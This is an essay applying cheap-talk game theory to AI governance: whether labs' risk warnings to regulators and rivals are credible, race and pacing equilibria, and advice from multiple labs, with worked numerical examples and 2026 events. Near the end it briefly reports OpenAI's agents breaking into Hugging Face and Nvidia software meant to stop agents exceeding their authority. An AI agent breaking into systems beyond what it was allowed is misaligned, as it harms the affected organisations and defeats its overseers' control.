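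Lipnowski and Ravid's theorem establishes how much the sender can gain this way. Any plan for informing the listener, even one the sender wouldn't stick to, has a message that gives the sender its lowest payoff. The sender can get that payoff in equilibrium, provided it is at least as high as the payoff from saying nothing, and no equilibrium gives the sender more than the highest such minimum across all plans. Revealing which reform is good would give the sender 1 or 2, so that plan's minimum is 1, and no other plan has a higher one. The sender can always make good news vaguer until it is worth no more than bad news, but it can't raise the payoff from bad news.

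The theorem also shows that if the lawmaker can only accept or reject a single reform, neither side gains from talking. More generally, Lipnowski and Ravid's 2017 version of the paper shows that a sender can't persuade a listener who has only two options if the sender always prefers the same one. So if a regulator can only ban or allow a model, a lab that never wants a ban can't lower the chance of one by talking. Talking can help the lab only if the regulator has at least three options.

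### If listeners don't quite know what the lab wants

Credibility that depends on exact indifference is fragile. Barton (2025), in *Robust Communication*, proved that a sender whose wishes don't depend on the state can no longer persuade anyone if those wishes are even slightly private. The two-risk example shows why. Suppose the lab minds alarm about hacking up to 2 percent more or less than alarm about biological weapons, and only the lab knows the figure. A lab that minds alarm about hacking slightly more would always name biological weapons as the larger risk, and a lab that minds it slightly less would always name hacking. The ranking would then depend only on the lab's preferences, so no one could learn about the risks from it.

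Chakraborty and Harbaugh had considered this kind of uncertainty and were more optimistic. They found that a lab's comparisons remain credible if it has only a few possible sets of preferences and there are more risks to compare than sets, or if one set is much more likely than the rest. They also pointed out that the gain from lying approaches zero as the lab's preferences approach the ideal case. But outsiders can't narrow a real lab's interests to a short list, so Barton's assumption seems more realistic.

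Barton's remedy is a sender who cares a little about the truth or about the listener. Suppose the lab in the two-risk example also loses 0.1 times the regulator's total squared error, because it has some interest in the regulator looking in the right place. A short calculation shows that it then names the larger risk whenever the two differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. If every figure between −2 and +2 percent is equally likely, it names the right one about 95 percent of the time. A lab's interest in its own survival is of this kind, and even a weak interest can make a ranking informative. It would help much less with a claim about the total, because the lab's main interest still biases that claim in one direction.

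The think tank's strategy is somewhat more robust than most. In *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games*, Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) studied which equilibria survive in two-state games when the sender's preferences differ slightly from what the model assumes. The think-tank game has equilibria with every average payoff from 0 to 1, but only the two extremes can survive such changes. The equilibrium with a payoff of 1 survives only some of them, while babbling, with a payoff of 0, survives them all.

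The sender's best equilibrium can also break down if the receiver has even a tiny amount of private information about the state. According to *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Steg and colleagues, 2023), it survives only in special cases, such as when one message sometimes reveals the state for certain. The think tank meets that condition because it recommends reform 1 only when reform 1 is good, but a lab that never makes an unambiguous admission would not.

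Caring about the listener doesn't always help a speaker communicate either. Barton found that it helps when the listener is choosing an amount, such as how much of an asset to buy or sell, but can hinder communication when the options differ in kind. Barton gives the example of an insurance broker who earns more from policies with broader coverage. A broker who cares only about commission can sometimes persuade customers, while one who also sympathizes with them may be unable to. A regulator choosing between a light set of rules and a fuller set that includes them faces a choice much like that of the broker's customers, so a lab's goodwill would not necessarily make its advice more credible.

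## Can rival labs credibly warn one another?

Unlike a regulator, which responds to a warning by deciding on a rule, a rival lab decides whether to slow its own research. The lab that gave the warning then decides whether to slow down too. The rival therefore has to judge both what that lab knows and what it will do, because a lab could have reasons to warn of danger, promise to slow down and race anyway.

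Economists worked out most of this theory for firms deciding whether to invest and countries deciding whether to arm. A few papers from 2026 model AI labs directly.

### A warning that helps the speaker either way

Suppose a rival can either race or pace, where pacing means developing no faster than safety work can keep up. A lab with alarming test results wants the rival to pace because an accident at the rival could kill everyone. A lab with reassuring results also wants the rival to pace, because the lab could then take the rival's customers. Since both would give the same warning, the rival has no reason to act on it, just as a regulator has no reason to act on warnings from a lab that always wants stricter rules.

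Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, studied games in which the speaker also acts. They proved that if the listener has only two options, and the speaker prefers the same one regardless of what the speaker knows or later does, then no message changes the listener's behavior in any equilibrium. The proof uses only the speaker's incentives, so it should apply to a warning about a shared danger as well as to a statement about the speaker's own plans.

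Their main example has two firms deciding whether to invest, but the same payoffs apply equally well to two labs deciding whether to pace. If both pace, each gains 100. Pacing lowers a lab's payoff by either 90 or 110. A lab also gains *x* whenever the other one paces, whether or not it paces itself.

| What the speaker does | Listener paces | Listener races |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost (90), paces | 10 + *x* | −90 |
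| Low cost (90), races | *x* | 0 |
| High cost (110), paces | −10 + *x* | −110 |
| High cost (110), races | *x* | 0 |

The listener has the low cost and thinks there is a four in five chance that the speaker does too. Compared with racing, pacing would at best give the listener a four in five chance of gaining 10 and a one in five chance of losing 90. That is an average loss of 10, so without talk both labs race.

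Suppose a lab gains *x* when the other lab paces. If *x* is −1, a high-cost speaker will race anyway and loses 1 if the listener paces, so it admits that its cost is high. The listener can then believe a speaker that claims a low cost, and both pace. If *x* is +1, joint pacing is worth more to both labs, but a high-cost speaker now gains when the listener paces. It therefore claims a low cost too, and both labs race in every equilibrium.

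For labs that sell to the same customers, *x* is almost certainly positive, because a lab that races while its rival holds back wins business and faces one fewer source of accidents. The solution described earlier is still available when a regulator or some other third party hears the same claim, but not when two labs talk only to each other.

### Aumann's objection to promises

Robert Aumann's objection to the stag hunter's promise, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), has the same source. The hunter gains if the other hunts stag, whatever he plans to hunt himself. Baliga and Morris explain that this matters when he expects the other hunter to ignore his promise and hunt rabbits, but thinks there is some chance of being believed. His best choice is then to promise to hunt stag and hunt rabbits instead.

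They also found two conditions that together are enough for complete honesty when one side has private information about its own payoffs. First, the speaker must want the listener to respond in the best way to whatever the speaker is about to do. This is a strong form of the self-signaling condition, and it fails when *x* is +1. Second, an honest statement must lead to the outcome the speaker would choose if it could commit in advance. In their example of a failure, a firm can afford to adopt new software but prefers that both firms keep the old kind, so it pretends that its costs are high and neither firm invests. A lab that could afford to pace but earned more when everyone raced would likewise say that competition left it no choice.

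People keep such promises more often than Aumann's argument implies. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had 252 people in Barcelona, mostly undergraduates, play stag hunts or a prisoner's dilemma for money. In the stag hunts, each player earned 90 if both took the risky action and 70 if both played safe. A player who played safe while the other took the risk earned 80. When one player could first send a written note saying what he intended to do, 86 percent of pairs reached the best outcome. Without notes, 13 to 21 percent did, depending on how much a player lost by taking the risk alone.

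The notes stopped working in the prisoner's dilemma, where the incentives were different. There, 79 percent of senders announced that they would cooperate, but only 12 percent of those did. The notes also worked much less well in a stag hunt where the sender had to choose his action before writing. Joseph Farrell had predicted this. A sender who hasn't decided yet may choose to cooperate because he expects the other player to believe him, but one who has already decided to play safe can only gain by lying.

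Charness also describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages and the results were weaker. Players announced the risky action 81 percent of the time and took it 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. The weaker results may be partly because a player who meant to play safe had more to gain, relative to the best payoff, by persuading the other to take the risk. He gained 200 against a best payoff of 1,000, compared with 10 against a best payoff of 90 in Charness's game.

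AI labs look more like the harder cases. A lab that plans to race gains a lot if a rival holds back. It may also have made much of its decision before it speaks, by signing contracts for computing power as large as Anthropic's. These contracts don't force a lab to train the most dangerous model it can, but they make it expensive to leave the chips idle.

### How a small suspicion becomes a certain race

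So far the listener has had substantial doubts about the speaker. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), a much smaller doubt is enough to cause a race between two sides that almost certainly both prefer peace.

Each of two countries decides whether to build new weapons. Each has some reluctance to build, which can be moral as well as about the expense, but neither knows how reluctant the other is. A very few countries have so little reluctance that they would arm against anybody. A slightly more reluctant country would rather not arm, but it fears meeting one of those few, so it arms too. That gives the next country more to fear, and so on through increasingly reluctant countries.

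The following numbers apply the model to two labs. If both pace, each gets 0. A lab that paces while the other races loses 12. A lab that races pays its own cost, *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and it gains 0.094 if the other paces. If a lab thinks the other will race with probability *p*, it should race when

*c* < 0.094(1 − *p*) + 12*p*.

Labs with a cost below 0.094 race whatever they expect the other lab to do. Fewer than 1 percent of labs are like this, but the chance of facing one makes racing worthwhile for any lab with a cost below 0.21, which is 2 percent of labs. The chance of facing one of those labs makes racing worthwhile at costs up to 0.34, and the share of labs that race rises to 3 percent, then 5, 7 and 9. After 17 steps it includes every lab. In the only equilibrium, both labs are certain to race, although there is a 98 percent chance that both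 would rather pace together.

The spiral requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If *F*(*c*) is the share of players whose cost is below *c*, and *d* is the loss from holding back alone, then *F*(*c*) × *d* must be at least *c* at every cost. The condition holds in the example, because 12 × *c*/10 is always more than *c*. It fails if low-cost players are rare enough, because fear then stops spreading to players with higher costs. The spiral also can't start if everyone knows one side's cost, so a lab with transparent motives could prevent it even if its rival's motives were hidden.

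### How costless messages can stop it

If both labs can send a message before they choose, it seems that each would send whichever one sounded friendliest, because each wants the other to pace. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is still certain when only the tough labs announce that they are tough.

What can work is an equilibrium in which the toughest labs and the most peaceful ones say the same thing, while a group in between says something else. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

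| Lab's cost of racing | Share of labs | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 15% | "We are doves" | Races |
| 1.5 to 2 | 5% | "We are hawks" | Paces if the other also says "hawks", otherwise races |
| Above 2 | 80% | "We are doves" | Paces if the other also says "doves", otherwise races |

Both labs pace 64 percent of the time and both race 12 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, one lab races while the other paces because it trusted the first.

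No lab gains by changing its message. The toughest labs want the other lab to hold back, which it does four times in five when they say "doves" and would do one time in twenty if they said "hawks". The labs in the middle care most about matching the other lab's action. When they say "hawks", a race usually follows, but they always know what the other lab will do. A peaceful lab with a cost of 6 loses 2.1 on average by saying "doves", even though tough labs sometimes exploit it. It would lose 5.7 by saying "hawks", and 6 if nobody could talk.

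The friendly message is hardly reassuring in itself. After two labs have both said "doves", each should put the chance that the other will race at 15.8 percent, slightly more than the 15 percent of labs that are very tough. The talk helps because labs with costs between 1.5 and 2, which would have raced out of fear and led others to race, do not say "doves". If they did, the chance of the other lab racing would rise above 16.0 percent, and a lab with a cost of 2 races only if it thinks the chance is above that level.

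Baliga and Sjöström's general theorem is that the game with talk has an equilibrium in which the chance of a race falls almost to zero as players who would race against anybody (committed racers) become rare enough. The theorem assumes that both sides talk and both act, that each side's cost is independent of the other's, and, most important, that almost every player would gain little by racing against a rival that paces. If each side would race even when it expected the other to pace, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and talk is useless. There is also an equilibrium in which both labs ignore all messages and race. In a third, messages are informative, but the labs avoid a race only about half the time when committed racers are rare.

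It is doubtful that AI labs satisfy the most important assumption. A lab expects to gain a lot from racing alone if it believes the first company to automate its own research will win everything, but not if it thinks the winner will lose control of its system along with everyone else. Only a lab with the second belief could use this kind of talk, even if the two labs agreed about nearly everything else.

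The historical cases in the paper are also mixed. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 and was ready to build warships if Germany refused, which it did. In 1935 Britain accepted Hitler's promise to keep the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, and he used the agreement as cover for rearming. The 1963 test ban treaty may have been friendly talk that both sides meant.

### Warnings from private evidence

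*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting risk. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

The paper reports what it calls a hysteresis trap, in which labs fear losing their place in the race and so set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger joint action. The paper also reports that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival can come close to verifying the evidence for itself. This fits the general theory, in which a rival has good reason to suspect that any warning is an attempt to slow it down.

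Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows competitors how bad a larger one could be. If the winner takes everything, the disaster raises each lab's estimate of the damage but leaves the pressure to deploy first almost unchanged. A lab that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up, because a worse potential disaster gives it more reason to keep the rival from deploying first. In that model, a warning shot slows the labs only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make companies liable for the harm.

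### How much danger it takes to make pacing possible

Amodei's call to pace the frontier prompted Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, to ask when profit-seeking labs would slow down without a government. In their model, two labs choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*. While the more advanced lab's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both labs face a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each lab's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

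The result depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. Profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when labs race together than when they pace together. If the effective hazard is below that figure, the extra growth is worth the danger, so racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. A leading lab that paces while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard is above this second figure, the leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so pacing is an equilibrium but universal racing is not. Between the two figures, both are equilibria.

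With one of their sets of values (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½), the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The last column of the table is an inference from the model, which does not include communication.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | What talk between the labs could do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Nothing through promises; evidence of greater danger could matter |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Help the labs settle on pacing |
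| Above 1 | Pacing | Little, if both labs already know the hazard |

Talk could matter most in the middle range, because there each lab would keep to pacing if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the hazard is 0.9 and one lab is slightly ahead. If the leader races at once, its future profits are worth 0.3448 in the model's units. If it slows until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, they are worth 0.3396, so the leader prefers to race.

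But suppose the rival starts pacing once the two are level. By the same formulas, the leader would then get 0.370, so it should slow down if it thinks the chance of this is more than about 17 percent. A promise wouldn't have to be very convincing to persuade it. Aumann's objection still applies, because in this model a lab always benefits when its rival slows down, so a rival that meant to race would make the same promise. The experiments suggest that some listeners would believe it anyway.

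Real labs don't know how large the hazard is and disagree about it, so they may also disagree about which row of the table applies to them. A believable warning could then do more than a promise, by convincing a rival that the danger is high enough to make racing a mistake. But this is also the warning a lab would most want to give when it is false.

The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, and labs that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to pace. But what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile doesn't lead to pacing from every starting point. If safety knowledge is already far behind, the leading lab keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

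Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about one lab going first. Gan models three racing labs, using inputs taken largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that suited the labs jointly would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Each lab picks one constant research effort for the whole period, so none can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both, which is why restraint can spread there.

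### When labs can hide how far they have got

All of this assumes that a lab sees immediately when its rival speeds up, but a lab may use a model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A lab can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds.

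If the hazard is low, pacing is impossible however short the lag is, and if the hazard is high enough, pacing can last however long the lag is. In the middle range, pacing can last only if the lag is below some limit. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The less dangerous the labs believe racing to be, the faster each must be able to catch the other cheating. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through evaluators stationed inside each company, which is the first step of Amodei's plan.

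More openness doesn't always help. Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a related model in which labs decide when to stop and are unsure whether their rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. In that range, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each lab loses little by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

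Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask whether a race is safer when the competitors know each other's capabilities. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology, and any effort a state puts into safety reduces its performance by the same amount. The states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut safety drastically to get ahead if they learn that their capabilities are close.

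Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. The parameter *m* measures this, and a state with a performance lead of *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*mk*)). With a lead of 0.2, the probability is 55 percent if *m* is 1 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version written about AI, presents this as a correction to a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the better performer always wins, so openness looks more dangerous than it usually is.

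The atomic bomb is one of their cases. Fear of a German bomb pushed the American project ahead despite worries about its safety, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare outcomes under different levels of knowledge and don't model communication, but their result matters for warnings because a warning reveals capability. A lab that announces that its model can break into well-defended computer systems also shows its rivals how far it has progressed. A rival far behind might stop competing. One that is nearly level might cut its safety testing to get ahead, especially if it thought, as many people at the labs do, that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

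### The employees' statement of July 2026

Two months before Amodei's essay, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version has 1,171 signatures, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a later count of 1,386. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior people from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work.

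The request is addressed to a government, but labs can also learn something about one another from it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a personal comment that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, so labs that privately agree may still lack common knowledge. In Baliga and Sjöström's spiral, nearly every player would rather pace together, but they race because none can be sure what the others will do.

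The statement is somewhat better evidence of a real wish to coordinate than a promise of restraint would be, because it asks for government tools that could slow the lab itself as well as its rivals. A lab that planned to race would gladly promise restraint but would be less glad to see a government acquire such tools. However, a lab in the lead might want everyone held to the same speed for its own reasons.

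The statement also doesn't commit anyone to pacing development. The signers ask for the option to do so, and they are employees, most of whom can't decide what their company does. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. If that is right, the labs are either in a range where racing is the only equilibrium or in the middle range and stuck in the wrong equilibrium. The statement can help only in the second case. Schulman wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

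On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from speeding up as before.

Near-unanimous support for pacing is hard to interpret. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call within a day. In the numerical example above, 95 percent of labs say they are doves even when the talk is working, so one would expect three friendly replies. One would expect the same replies if every lab endorsed pacing automatically and the words meant nothing. The endorsements are informative if a lab with mixed feelings would instead have said openly that it intended to race. If such a lab would endorse pacing along with everyone else, its rivals should go on fearing it, and the spiral can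 start again.

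## Does an outside listener learn more from several competing labs?

Because several companies build similar systems, a regulator can ask all of them rather than rely on one lab's word. Whether this helps depends more on how the labs' interests differ than on how many labs there are.

### Three labs and a majority

Suppose three labs all know whether a new kind of model is dangerous, and the regulator believes whatever at least two of them say. If two labs tell the truth, the third can't change the outcome by lying, so it may as well be honest too. It is therefore an equilibrium for all three to be honest, however much each would like to mislead the regulator. The same reasoning works on the scale from 0 to 1 if the regulator takes the middle of the three reports. The reasoning fails with two labs, because the regulator can't tell which one lied when they disagree.

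A lab also loses nothing by lying. If all three labs want light rules and each expects the others to say "safe", one lab telling the truth would not change the majority. The labs don't need to meet to arrange this. Having some labs that want looser rules and others that want stricter ones doesn't help, because if all three are biased, at least two must be biased in the same direction, and those two form a majority.

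The majority rule can also fail when labs have different evidence. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely, and each lab runs its own test, which is right 80 percent of the time. If all three labs report honestly, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, so listening to all three is better than listening to one. But a lab's report changes the majority only when the other two labs' tests give opposite results, which happens 32 percent of the time. Those two results cancel out, so a lab whose own test showed danger should then put the chance of danger at 80 percent. If it favors restrictions only when that chance is above 90 percent, it will say "safe" despite its test result.

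*Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) also considers cases in which the senders and the listener would disagree even if both knew the truth. For AI, an example might be a moderate danger that the regulator would restrict and the labs would not. A lab's report matters only when the other reports leave the regulator so close to acting that one more could decide it. With many labs, such a close decision is itself strong evidence that the danger is not grave, so each lab is tempted to say "safe" whatever its test showed. Chen proved that each message becomes almost uninformative as the number of senders grows, and that the listener can't learn the whole truth however many senders there are.

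*Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders* (Rubanov, 2025) offers a more hopeful result. It constructs an equilibrium that quickly approaches full revelation as the number of senders grows, even if their biases are large and they occasionally observe something unrelated to the truth. But both results concern large numbers of senders, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

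A regulator may also be unsure which labs share its interests. Lahr and Winkelmann (2019) found that when this uncertainty is large enough, the best form of communication is a vote with a qualified majority. A vote limits the damage a dishonest lab can do, but it gives the best-informed lab no more weight than the others.

### Consulting two labs in turn

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who hears one expert and then a second, who has heard the first. The decision maker never learns everything this way. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. With biases of +0.05 and +0.1, for example, the regulator still can't do better than the three ranges it could learn from the first lab, because the second lab has little reason to correct an exaggeration that suits it.

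Experts with opposite biases always help. Suppose one lab wants the restriction to be ⅓ stricter than the regulator would choose, and the other wants it ⅓ looser. Each is too biased to tell the regulator anything alone, since the limit is 0.25. The following equilibrium applies Krishna and Morgan's setup to them:

- When the danger *t* is above ⅔, the first lab reports it exactly. Otherwise it says "lower", and the regulator sets ⅓.
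- When the first lab gives a number, the second lab can object. The regulator then sets a restriction ⅔ below that number.

If *t* is 0.8, the second lab wants about 0.47. When the first lab honestly reports 0.8, an objection would lead to 0.13, which is as far from 0.47 as 0.8 is, so the second lab has no reason to object. If the first lab claims 0.9 instead, an objection leads to 0.23. The second lab prefers that to 0.9, so it objects, and the first lab ends up with 0.23 instead of the 0.8 it would have got by being honest. The regulator's expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.025, even though neither lab's report would be useful alone. Krishna and Morgan also showed that opposed experts can sometimes reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

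In theory, the regulator can do even better by asking each lab without letting it hear the other's answer. If both labs are inclined to exaggerate, the regulator can act on the lower of their two estimates. Neither lab can then raise the restriction alone, so if one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating. If their biases are opposed, the regulator can deter lying by answering contradictory reports with a restriction that neither lab would want.

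Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, gave reasons to distrust these equilibria. Two exaggerating labs could agree beforehand to add 0.1 to their reports, and neither would risk anything by doing so. If labs also sometimes make honest mistakes, two different reports no longer prove that somebody lied, and a regulator that responded with an extreme restriction would be acting on an unfounded belief. A sensible regulator would adjust its estimate a little in response to each report, so at least one lab would gain by slightly distorting its own.

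Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, replied that senders can still reveal almost everything if their errors are small. They cut the scale into many short ranges and give each range a two-digit label. One sender reports the first digit and the other reports the second. Changing either digit moves the receiver's action a long way, so neither sender can exaggerate slightly. This works only if the scale is long compared with the biases, and Ambrus and Lu offer it mainly as a design for someone who can choose how to question experts. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, required equilibria to survive a wide variety of beliefs about errors. In the equilibria that remained, the receiver learns only a range, as with a single sender, and the best senders to consult are those with small and opposite biases.

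### Asking each lab a different question

The published version of Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that two biased experts can usually reveal everything they know, however large their biases, when the decision has more than one dimension.

One lab might sell programming tools and another might sell to drug companies. The first would care only about loosening the rules on hacking, and the second only about loosening the rules on biological weapons. The regulator could then rely on the first lab for the danger of biological weapons and on the second for the danger of hacking. Neither lab would gain by lying, because its statements wouldn't affect the rule it wants loosened.

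The method also works when both labs are biased on both issues, as long as their biases don't lie along the same line. Suppose lab A wants hacking rules 0.2 stricter and biology rules 0.1 stricter than the regulator would choose, while lab B wants them 0.1 and 0.2 stricter. The regulator asks A only for the danger from hacking plus twice the danger from biology, and B only for twice the danger from hacking plus the danger from biology. If the true dangers are 0.3 for hacking and 0.4 for biology, A reports 1.1, B reports 1.0, and the regulator solves the two equations to recover both figures.

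Lab A would like both rules set at 0.5. If it raises its report to 1.25, the regulator raises the biology rule from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers the hacking rule from 0.3 to 0.25. Hacking was already further from what A wanted, so its total squared loss rises from 0.050 to 0.063. A can move the two rules only in opposite directions, and of the combinations it can reach, an honest report produces the one it likes best. The regulator therefore learns the exact truth even though both labs want stricter rules on both risks.

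This equilibrium answers some of the objections to the simpler ones. It survives rare mistakes, because any two reports correspond to a possible pair of dangers and so never contradict each other. With squared losses, the labs also can't gain from a deal made beforehand, because at least one of them would want to break it.

However, it depends on the dangers having no upper or lower limits. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) describe a policymaker dividing a fixed budget among education, the military and health care, with reports from one analyst who favors education and another who favors the military. If the reports together call for spending more than the whole budget, the policymaker knows that something is wrong but has no obvious way to tell what. The same would happen if lab A reported 2.5 in the earlier example, because the danger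 of hacking would come out below zero. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that with such limits, large biases rule out full revelation unless they point in similar directions. If similar reports must also lead to similar decisions, even small biases rule it out in many cases. Some information still gets through, however large the biases are, unless they are exactly opposed.

The labs' own uncertainty also limits what a regulator can learn from them. In *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004), Battaglini found that full revelation is never possible when each expert has only noisy evidence, though experts can come close if the evidence is good. The regulator must also know the direction of each lab's bias on each question, and people disagree about this for AI labs.

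Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested the theory in a laboratory in *Communication with multiple senders*. Two experts knew the right choice on two issues and advised a decision maker, who had to find it among 129,600 possibilities. When each expert was unbiased on one issue, just under a quarter of the decisions were exactly right, and many more were close. When the biases were rotated so that the decision maker had to combine advice across issues, as the regulator does with labs A and B, that success disappeared. In every version, most experts exaggerated in their own favor. The decision makers could have corrected for this, but they treated the two issues as unrelated and ignored what advice on one revealed about the other.

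Vespa and Wilson suggest framing debates so that people can simply believe each expert on a separate issue. A legislature could do this by asking each company about the risks it has least reason to misrepresent, instead of asking all of them how dangerous AI is.

### Who warns and who reassures

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis) have warned of catastrophe for years. In May 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the time, the best-known skeptic at a large lab was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

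By 2026 the most prominent skeptic was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips the labs use to train their models. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) collects many of his remarks. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) report others.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
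|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" |
| June 2023 | LeCun | Fears that AI threatens humanity are "preposterously ridiculous" |
| July 2026 | Huang | The idea that AI would end humanity is "complete nonsense" |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Self-improving AI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all" |
| September 12, 2026 | Musk, on Amodei's call to pace development | "Dario is right" |
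| September 2026 | Huang, on the world ending in 2030 | "There is 0% chance" |
| September 23, 2026 | Huang, on forecasts of doom | "Enough predictions" |
| September 24, 2026 | Huang, on existential fears | A "distraction" that is "not grounded on science" |
| September 28, 2026 | Huang, on AI's potential | It "will only be realized if we solve AI safety" |

Altman and Hassabis also backed Amodei's call on September 12. *AI leaders clash over safety fears after Anthropic whistleblower says AI could* (Martindale, 2026) lists Chinese authorities and President Trump with Huang on the other side. Martindale also found that supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were far less keen on a slowdown than companies with closed models.

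Some positions have changed. In July 2026 the chief scientist of Meta AI signed the employees' statement on pacing the frontier, and in September Meta joined the White House accord on safety controls. Huang still rejects talk of extinction, but he told CBS News that development should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." On September 28 Nvidia released software to keep AI agents from exceeding their authority, and one of its vice presidents said the software could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

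### Agreement among labs with the same interest

Warnings from three labs are much stronger evidence than a warning from one only if the labs decide independently whether to exaggerate. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. Each lab would certainly warn if it were, and would also warn half the time if it weren't, because it benefits from public alarm. One warning should raise the regulator's estimate to 33 percent. Three would raise it to 67 percent if the labs' decisions to exaggerate were independent. But if a shared incentive leads all three to give false warnings together, the estimate should stay at 33 percent, because the second and third warnings add no information.

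The September 12 agreement looks closer to the second case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all sell access to closed models and might all gain from tests that burden smaller competitors. Altman and Hassabis also spoke after Amodei, like the second expert in Krishna and Morgan's model, who has little reason to correct an exaggeration that suits him.

Their rivalry makes the agreement somewhat more informative than this suggests. A lab that knew Amodei's alarm was unfounded could have said so to try to win over his customers, or the president, but none of the three did. If the critics are right that alarm helps all the labs, though, silence was also in their interest.

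### Agreement across opposed interests

Huang's "0% chance" by itself reveals little about the danger, because Nvidia sells more chips when AI development runs at full speed, and a chip seller would want people to believe the claim whether or not it was true. In the example with two opposed labs, the second lab's objection is useful because that lab would stay silent if the first were telling the truth. If someone objects to every warning, their objections can't help a listener tell true warnings from false ones. Huang has accused the people who warn of having "ulterior reasons", and a listener could ask whether he has them too.

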